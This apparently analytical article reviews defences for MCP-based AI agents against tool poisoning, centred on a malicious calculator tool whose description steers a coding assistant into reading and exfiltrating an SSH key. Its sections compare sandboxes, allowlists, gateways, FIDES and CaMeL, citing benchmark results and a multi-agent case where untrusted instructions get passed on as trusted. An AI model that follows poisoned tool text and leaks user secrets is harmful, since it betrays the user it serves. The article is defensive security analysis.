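In their March 2026 post, the MCP maintainers listed five open proposals for more labels or closely related features. GitHub and OpenAI jointly wrote one, on trust and sensitivity, after finding gaps when they ran MCP in their own products. Another covers governance and the user interface. The other three would add `unsafeOutputHint`, `secretHint` and `trustedHint`.

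More annotations could help a host detect when a session meets all three conditions for data theft. For instance, the host could ask for approval more often after a tool has returned a stranger's text. But the maintainers say that annotations do not make a model resist injection. In the original discussion of whether clients could rely on them, contributor Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server.

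This may go slightly too far, because only reassuring labels, such as read-only, are dangerous for a host to believe. Believing a warning does little harm. If the calculator's operator labels the tool destructive, for example, the host can show an extra dialog.

Shaikh and Montaruli propose a different label, which would distinguish descriptive text from instructions so that hosts could treat them differently. This label has the same weakness, since the stranger could mark the request for the SSH key as descriptive text. It would help only if the host checked the text against the label, and that check would have the same problems as scanning.

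Many hosts also make little use of the tool annotations they already have. When the maintainers wrote their post, no client let users filter tools by annotation or showed annotations in its approval dialogs.

### Five rejected reports

Before publishing their study, Shaikh and Montaruli sent four organisations five reports about weaknesses of this kind. The organisations rejected all five.

| Recipient | Subject | Reason for rejection |
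|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Authenticity of data from servers | The library should pass on the information exactly as specified |
| LangChain | Tool inputs that bypass schema validation | The software works as intended |
| Microsoft, for AutoGen | Changes to a tool's schema | The attacker must already control the server, and AutoGen's documentation treats MCP servers as trusted |
| MCP's software development kit | Rug pulls | Protection comes from the host's review of tool calls |
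| deepset, for Haystack | Tool poisoning | Users should vet outside servers as they would any other outside service |

In its first reply, LangChain said that its library "is not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". deepset promised to explain the risk more clearly in its documentation. Microsoft's reply was about AutoGen, which is a separate project from the AG2 framework in the researchers' experiment.

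Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that there is a "structural accountability vacuum", in which each organisation passes responsibility to another. The replies support their claim that none of the four organisations agreed to check tool descriptions, but are less clear about who should. The researchers interpret LangChain's replies as leaving validation to the companies that make models, but the sentences they quote don't mention those companies. In addition, the second LangChain report was about checking arguments, not the content of descriptions.

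The researchers also write that MCP's specification has no mandatory requirements for handling tool descriptions, but they cite the November 2024 version, and the current one requires clients to distrust annotations from untrusted servers. The Coalition for Secure AI quotes a broader principle from the specification, that descriptions of tool behaviour "should be considered untrusted, unless obtained from a trusted server". Microsoft's reply assumed instead that a connected server is trusted. These positions are compatible only if someone has vetted the server before connecting it, and neither the protocol nor AutoGen does that.

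### The case for leaving it to the host

A protocol defines the form of messages, and a poisoned description has the correct form. No rule about form can distinguish "read the configuration file first" in an honest tool's description from the same sentence in a malicious one. Only honest operators would follow a requirement to describe their tools honestly. MCP's documentation acknowledges this limit.

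The host is in a better position to judge descriptions than a software library because it has information about which other tools the user has connected and may have information about which publishers the user's employer has approved. A library has no information about whether a description comes from a stranger or from the developer's own colleagues. If LangChain rejected every description that the researchers' scanner flags, it would block about 7% of harmless tools, including those on servers that a company wrote for itself. A library that altered descriptions without notice would also make errors hard to trace.

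The weak point in this argument is that many hosts don't check tool descriptions. A developer who builds an application with a popular framework is creating the host, and may reasonably assume that the framework already deals with a well-known attack.

### The case for safe defaults

Protocols and frameworks can help without interpreting tool descriptions. A program can detect a changed description by comparing its hash with an earlier one. MCP could require clients to ask for approval when a definition changes, just as it already requires them to show the full command before a one-click installation. A framework could store the hashes and let the developer decide how to handle a mismatch. Pydantic AI's rule against duplicate tool names already blocks some attacks without examining the descriptions.

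Shaikh and Montaruli want the protocol to support pinned descriptions, and they want frameworks to scan new descriptions and ask for human approval. They point out that the alternative is to depend on the model's resistance, which varies greatly, may change with any update, and is not guaranteed by any provider.

Checking by default also has drawbacks. Each new approval request adds to those that users already ignore, and a signature system needs publishers, registries and hosts to agree on whose keys to trust. These are good reasons to make the rules adjustable, but weaker reasons to leave them out, because a beginner is unlikely to switch on a check they have never heard of. A company that controls both ends of a connection can still switch off any check it doesn't need.

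Tool descriptions are written in natural language, which is a convincing reason not to make frameworks reject suspicious wording. That reason doesn't apply to detecting changes in a description, because the check is mechanical, and without it in the framework every host would have to build its own. The host, the user or the user's employer still has to decide whether the calculator's operator deserves trust in the first place.

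### Official guidance in 2026

The recent guidance mostly addresses organisations that use MCP. In May 2026 the NSA described the protocol's design as flexible and underspecified, and compared it to early web protocols. It warned that a trusted server can often gain new capabilities without anyone's approval. It advised organisations to choose maintained projects, audit their code, and be cautious about automatic tool discovery unless they can verify where the tools come from.

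The NSA also recommends adding signatures and expiry times to MCP messages. These would stop an outsider from altering a message or replaying an old one, but would not stop the calculator's operator, who is the legitimate sender. The NSA's advice to log every call with its exact parameters is more relevant, because the log would show the key being sent.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, includes tool poisoning as the third entry in its *MCP Top 10*, which is still in beta, and lists software supply chain attacks separately. In December 2025, OWASP also released a list for AI agents in general. Microsoft classifies its invoice scenario under two of that list's categories, tool misuse and supply chain vulnerabilities. A shared list gives security teams a common name for the problem, but it doesn't make anyone responsible for fixing it.

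Microsoft gives the most specific advice on descriptions. It recommends that companies keep a list of approved publishers, require a named owner for every third-party server, and enable only the tools an agent needs. It also recommends inspecting descriptions for commands that don't belong in documentation, and offers its own product, Prompt Shields, for this. Microsoft tells customers to keep checking the servers they trust, which fits a little awkwardly with its reply to the researchers about AutoGen, that control of a trusted server was not a flaw in its framework. Both statements can be true, but together they make customers responsible for the checking.

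A large company can follow most of this advice by maintaining an approved list, paying someone to review changes and keeping the logs. A programmer who connects a calculator tool to an editor at home has no security team, and in practice gets whatever checks the editor's developer turned on.

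## Limiting what the agent can read and send

If a poisoned description gets past every check, the model may follow it. The stranger gets the SSH key only if the editor then opens the file and sends its contents to the calculator server. An ordinary program can block either step without interpreting the description. *MCP-DPT* describes the host as the last place a program can intervene before a tool runs. It also reports that most published defences concentrate on tools and leave gaps at the host.

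### Narrower access to files

Least privilege is the rule that a program should have only the access its task requires. A programmer who is fixing a web page needs the assistant to read the project's folder, not the whole home directory. If the editor's file tool accepts only paths inside that folder, it returns an error when the model follows the poisoned description and tries to read the private key, which is stored elsewhere. The attack fails because the key never enters the context, so the model can't put it in the calculator's text field.

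If the file tool can read only the project folder, an attacker could still ask for a file inside it, such as a `.env` file with a database password. The limit also applies only to that tool, so an assistant with a shell can print a key stored outside the folder by running a command.

An operating-system sandbox can stop both the assistant's file tool and its shell commands from reading the programmer's private SSH key, because the limit applies to a whole process and any program that process starts. Running the assistant under its own user account has a similar effect, since the usual permissions on a private SSH key let only the owner's account read it. Either way, the settings have to restrict reading, because a sandbox that lets the assistant read the whole disk but write only to the project protects the programmer's files from damage but leaves the key exposed.

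The same rule applies to accounts on remote services. In GitHub's read-only mode, an assistant can read code but can't create the pull requests that leaked private information in Willison's example. Model Context Protocol reports that about 17% of users turn this mode on.

### Network rules, and a server that is already on the list

Even if the assistant can open the key, limiting outgoing connections might keep the key from reaching an attacker. With an allowlist, an administrator names the permitted destinations and a firewall blocks the rest. If a poisoned description causes the model to try to send the key to a website that isn't on the list, the firewall blocks the request. An allowlist that left out Shaikh and Montaruli's recording server would have blocked the requests that reached it in 742 runs.

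The same firewall lets the key through in the calculator attack, because the stranger's server has to be on the list for the calculator to work. The connection is normally encrypted, so the firewall can't inspect the arguments. Blocking network access for the assistant's shell commands doesn't help either, because the editor itself makes the tool call.

The MCP maintainers write that anyone who needs a guarantee against exfiltration should get it from network controls or sandboxing, not from annotations. To guarantee that the calculator can't exfiltrate data, a network rule would have to disconnect it.

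A gateway, a program that handles MCP messages between clients and servers, can inspect a call's arguments. It could accept `calculate_sum` only with two numbers and reject any call with a third field. The model would still read the key, but the gateway would stop the key from reaching the server. This works because addition needs no text. The same check wouldn't protect a translation tool, which has to accept free text, because that text could include a private key.

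*AEGIS* (Priya, Taylor and Araujo, 2026) describes a gateway, developed at IBM Research, that does inspect arguments, but to prevent requests that would overload a server, such as one for a thousand images. During set-up, a language model reads each tool's definition and identifies the parameters that control the size of a request or the resources it uses. Load tests then determine the highest safe value for each parameter. The gateway compares each call's arguments with those limits.

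The language model correctly classified the type of data a tool handles in 98.7% of 937 definitions, but matched parameters to standard names exactly in only 83.2%. In a test that sent an image server 200 simultaneous requests for 1,000 images each, four requests succeeded without AEGIS and all 200 succeeded with it. The gateway is meant to reject requests that large, so the successes presumably include its own quick replies. Finding the limit for that one tool took 118 test runs of about eight minutes each, or nearly 16 hours. The researchers did not measure how many legitimate tasks the limits would block.

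AEGIS would not stop the calculator attack. It has no rule about secret data, and sending a key of a few thousand characters would not count as an excessive request. Its language model also reads the servers' definitions, and the researchers did not test whether a poisoned definition could mislead it. If the attacker added the text field after set-up, AEGIS might not check the call, because it lets through calls that don't match a definition it has already analysed.

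### Separate sessions

If the programmer keeps the calculator and the private files in separate programs, the theft fails because the model that reads the poisoned description has no tool that can open the key. The programmer then has to copy sums between the programs by hand.

A host can enforce a similar separation within one session. The MCP maintainers give the example of a policy that, after a session has accessed private data, blocks tools that reach the outside world. When the model opens the key, the host marks the session and then refuses the call to the calculator. It would also refuse a legitimate calculation, because the rule ignores what a call contains. A coding assistant reads private files all day, so the host might block the calculator within minutes.

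### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control is more precise. The host records where each piece of data came from and who may read it, carries that record along as the agent uses the data, and checks it before each tool call. Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft adapted the technique to AI agents in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025).

In their scheme, data has a confidentiality label, which lists the people who may read it, and an integrity label, which marks it as trusted or untrusted depending on whether an outsider could have influenced it. For example, the SSH key is trusted and readable only by the programmer, while a public web page is untrusted and readable by anyone.

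When the agent combines data, the result's label includes the restrictions from every source. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one report, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. If either report is untrusted, so is the summary. If the agent rewrites the key in another alphabet, the new text keeps the key's label because it is derived from the key.

For exfiltration, the host should block a call if any argument depends on private data that the destination has no authority to receive. Let S(a) be the set of people who may read argument a, and R(d) the set of people who can read whatever reaches destination d. For data z derived from x and y:

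S(z) = S(x) ∩ S(y)

The host permits a call to d with arguments a₁ to aₙ only if:

R(d) ⊆ S(aᵢ) for every i from 1 to n

In words, everyone at the destination must have permission to read every argument. For the calculator, R(d) contains the stranger.

| Call to `calculate_sum` | Who may read the arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1249, 387 | Anyone may read both numbers | Allowed |
| 1249, 387, the SSH key | Anyone may read the numbers, but only the programmer may read the key | Blocked |

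The host doesn't consider the stranger's explanation of why the calculator needs the key, so a better explanation would not change the result.

Labels are hard to track through a language model because nobody can reliably tell which parts of its context it used to produce an output. The safe assumption is that it used all of them. Once the key is in the context, everything the model writes gets the key's label, including the numbers 1249 and 387. The host would then block even a legitimate request to add them, so the labels would be no better than the maintainers' simpler policy.

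Costa and colleagues avoid this by keeping restricted data out of the context. The host stores the data in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. If the model requests a call with that variable in the calculator's text field, the host checks the variable's label, blocks the call and returns the reason to the model. The two numbers keep their own labels, so the model can retry without the key and get the sum.

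*A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes much the same check for MCP. Each tool result would carry a label for the server it came from, and the host would block a call if an argument's label exceeded the receiving server's clearance. This depends on someone assigning the initial labels and clearances correctly. If the host treats every file as public, it will allow a call that sends the key to the untrusted server.

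### FIDES

Costa and colleagues built these ideas into a system called FIDES. One model plans the work. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the context, FIDES puts the data in a variable. A separate model with no tools can read the variable, for example to summarise an email, but the summary goes into another variable. If the planning model only needs to know whether the email requests a meeting, FIDES can restrict the answer to yes or no, which leaves almost no room for an attacker's instructions.

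FIDES can apply two rules before a tool call. The trusted-action rule allows an action with real consequences only if untrusted data did not influence it. The permitted-flow rule limits who receives data, using the formula above.

The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. The attacker's instructions are in data that tools return. With GPT-4o and no protection, 152 attacks succeeded after the researchers removed cases the benchmark had misjudged. When FIDES hid data in variables but didn't enforce its rules, 21 attacks succeeded, and when it enforced them, none did.

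This result depends on the labels and rules the researchers chose. In addition, FIDES tracks only direct copying of data. If the assistant calls a tool only when a private file contains a certain word, the tool's operator learns from the call that the file contains that word.

*A2M* (2026) reports less complete protection against attacks on MCP agents. It tested its own FIDES-style defence with the model GLM-4.6, and attacks still succeeded 20.6%, 22.9% and 11.1% of the time in three categories. The test did not use the original FIDES, so the failures may come from the implementation or the policies, but a host's developer could make the same mistakes.

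### CaMeL

Researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich presented CaMeL in 2025. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) explains its design. A "privileged" model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a Python program containing every tool call the task may need. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, processes the data those calls return. CaMeL runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and can check a policy before each call.

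This works well against the calculator that has a clean description but returns a false error message. The privileged model writes a program that adds 1,249 and 387. When the server returns the error with its request for the SSH key, the program is already complete and has no step that opens the key, so the stranger never receives it. The programmer sees an error instead of the sum.

*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDojo with 15 open-weight models, most of them small. Attacks succeeded in 20 of 13,935 runs, compared with 2,322 when the agents had no defence.

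Dividing work among several agents can undo this protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked three CaMeL agents to send a coworker a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent read a database, another sent messages, and a third coordinated them. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinator treated the instruction as untrusted data, but the coordinator then included it in its request to the messaging agent, which took the whole request as instructions from its user and sent the email.

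Each agent was secure by itself, but the label marking text as untrusted was lost when one agent passed the text to another. When the researchers gave agents a separate channel for untrusted data, the attack success rate on their multi-agent benchmark was 0.0%, compared with 0.2% when each agent used ordinary CaMeL and 12.9% without CaMeL. A programmer who keeps the calculator and private files in separate sessions needs the same precaution if those sessions can pass text to each other.

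### The description that everyone trusts

Neither FIDES nor CaMeL was designed for a poisoned tool description. Costa and colleagues assume that tool descriptions are trusted, and CaMeL's privileged model reads them before it writes its program. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a later Microsoft paper, states that tool poisoning is out of scope and that its threat model is the same as those of FIDES and CaMeL. The low success rates above are therefore for poisoned data and don't show how either system would handle the calculator's original attack.

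CaMeL's design suggests that its privileged model would read the untrusted server's tool description and, if deceived, write a program that opens the key and passes it to the calculator. Protecting the program from later interference wouldn't help, because it would already contain the instructions to steal the key. Only a policy restricting where the key may be sent could stop the call, and Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their agents without such policies.

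With FIDES, the outcome depends on how the host combines the two rules. Kolluri and colleagues let a tool send data out if the call satisfies either rule, reasoning that the user probably intended to share private data if nothing untrusted influenced the decision. This reasoning fails when a tool description is poisoned, because the system treats the description as trusted even though it comes from an untrusted server.

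| Configuration | Calculator call containing the key |
|---|---|
| CaMeL with no policy on data | Sent |
| CaMeL with a policy that keeps the key from the stranger | Blocked |
| FIDES, if either rule is enough | Sent |
| FIDES, if the permitted-flow rule is compulsory | Blocked |

A host could label the stranger's tool description as untrusted. Costa and colleagues' formal model includes a label for tool definitions, although FIDES always sets it to trusted. If the label were set to untrusted, everything the model wrote after the programmer connected the calculator would also be untrusted, and the trusted-action rule would block every consequential call in the session. This matches the risk, since the description could be influencing any of those calls, but it would make the editor nearly unusable. A strict host would in effect force the programmer to give the calculator its own session.

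The permitted-flow rule also misses some cases of tool shadowing. By default, FIDES treats what the user types as public, so if the programmer dictates an email and a poisoned description changes the recipient, the rule does not block the email.

Xu and colleagues' own system, CapLite, would catch the changed recipient. It allows a call that changes or sends something only if the user stated, or later confirmed, values such as the recipient or the amount. No attack succeeded against it in 13,935 runs. But CapLite also assumes that tool descriptions are honest, and it doesn't restrict what goes into free-text fields, such as the one where the calculator's operator wants the key.

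The model should not write the policy either. Xu and colleagues tested Progent, a defence in which the agent's own model decides which calls to permit, and attacks succeeded on 14 of the 15 models. A model that has already accepted the calculator's false requirement could easily write a policy that permits the calls needed to meet it.

### What strict limits cost

The main objection to these defences is that they stop agents from doing useful tasks. For example, a user may want the assistant to read a bill and pay it, but the trusted-action rule forbids a payment based on the bill because the bill is untrusted data. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks are like this. The figures below are the percentages of tasks that Costa and colleagues' agents completed with GPT-4o when not under attack.

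| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Rules, without hidden variables | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with rules | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Averaged over the four environments, task completion fell from 84% without protection to 50% with FIDES. Some of that loss came from the model rather than the rules, because GPT-4o often confused variable names or made unnecessary calls. With FIDES in place, OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, completed 68% of the travel tasks, compared with 41% for GPT-4o.

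CaMeL shows a similar pattern. In Xu and colleagues' tests without attacks, it completed 24.9% of tasks, compared with 59.4% for undefended agents. Small models often failed to write a program that would run, and one failed 68% of the time. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the loss in completed tasks from their multi-agent version tended to shrink as models improved, and was modest for the strongest ones. Better models still won't recover every lost task, because some require the agent to follow instructions in an untrusted document.

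These systems also take more time and computing. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that with GPT-4o, CaMeL needed about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens for a typical task. In *AttriGuard* (2026), CaMeL took 165 seconds per task under attack on a Gemini model, compared with 11 seconds for an undefended agent. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) reports that reusing earlier plans and replacing some model calls with ordinary code can cut token use and delay by up to half, though this comes from internal tests. FIDES can use far more tokens than CaMeL. On 17 tasks in which an agent operated a computer's screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) recorded 51.7 million input tokens for FIDES, 3.0 million for CaMeL and 1.8 million with no defence.

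Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual comparison is unfair because it sets a protected agent that never asks for help against an unprotected one that may do anything without asking. In practice, many hosts make the user approve consequential actions. An agent with information-flow control needs approval only when a call breaks a rule, so it can interrupt the user less often.

The researchers tested this on five runs of the AgentDojo benchmark with OpenAI's o3-mini. An ordinary agent that sought approval for every consequential action needed an average of 48.2 approvals per run, counting only the tasks it completed, while FIDES needed 18.8. Without any approvals, the ordinary agent completed 24.3% of the tasks and FIDES completed 50.1%. PRUDENTIA, a version of FIDES that tells the model about the rules so that it can plan with them in mind, completed 59.1%. The researchers assumed that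 people would approve the right requests, so the figures don't account for users' mistakes.

This answers part of the objection. Fewer interruptions may also make users more careful with those that remain. But if someone runs an agent unattended, with no approvals, the agent will complete fewer tasks with FIDES.

The objection is much weaker in the calculator's case. Adding numbers never requires an SSH key, so a rule that keeps the key from the calculator takes away nothing the programmer needs. Rules that stop untrusted text from influencing any important action would restrict useful work more. A host could adopt the permitted-flow rule for a few obvious secrets long before it was ready to enforce the rest.

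### What mainstream hosts provide

Mainstream hosts have mostly adopted the simpler controls. Kolluri and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's computer-use agent and GitHub Copilot rely on a person to confirm consequential actions before they are taken. The published tests of CaMeL and FIDES used research code, not commercial editors.

GitHub Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code can run read-only tools without approval but asks the user before running others. In the calculator attack, it could therefore open the SSH key without asking, and the programmer could stop the theft only by rejecting the call to the calculator.

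Codex and Claude Code have also offered operating-system sandboxes for shell commands since 2025. The sandbox prevents the theft only if it blocks reading the key and the same limit applies to the assistant's other file tools. A programmer at home can get much of the benefit by denying the assistant access to the folder that holds SSH keys. Uploading code over SSH may then need separate approval, but few other coding tasks require that folder.
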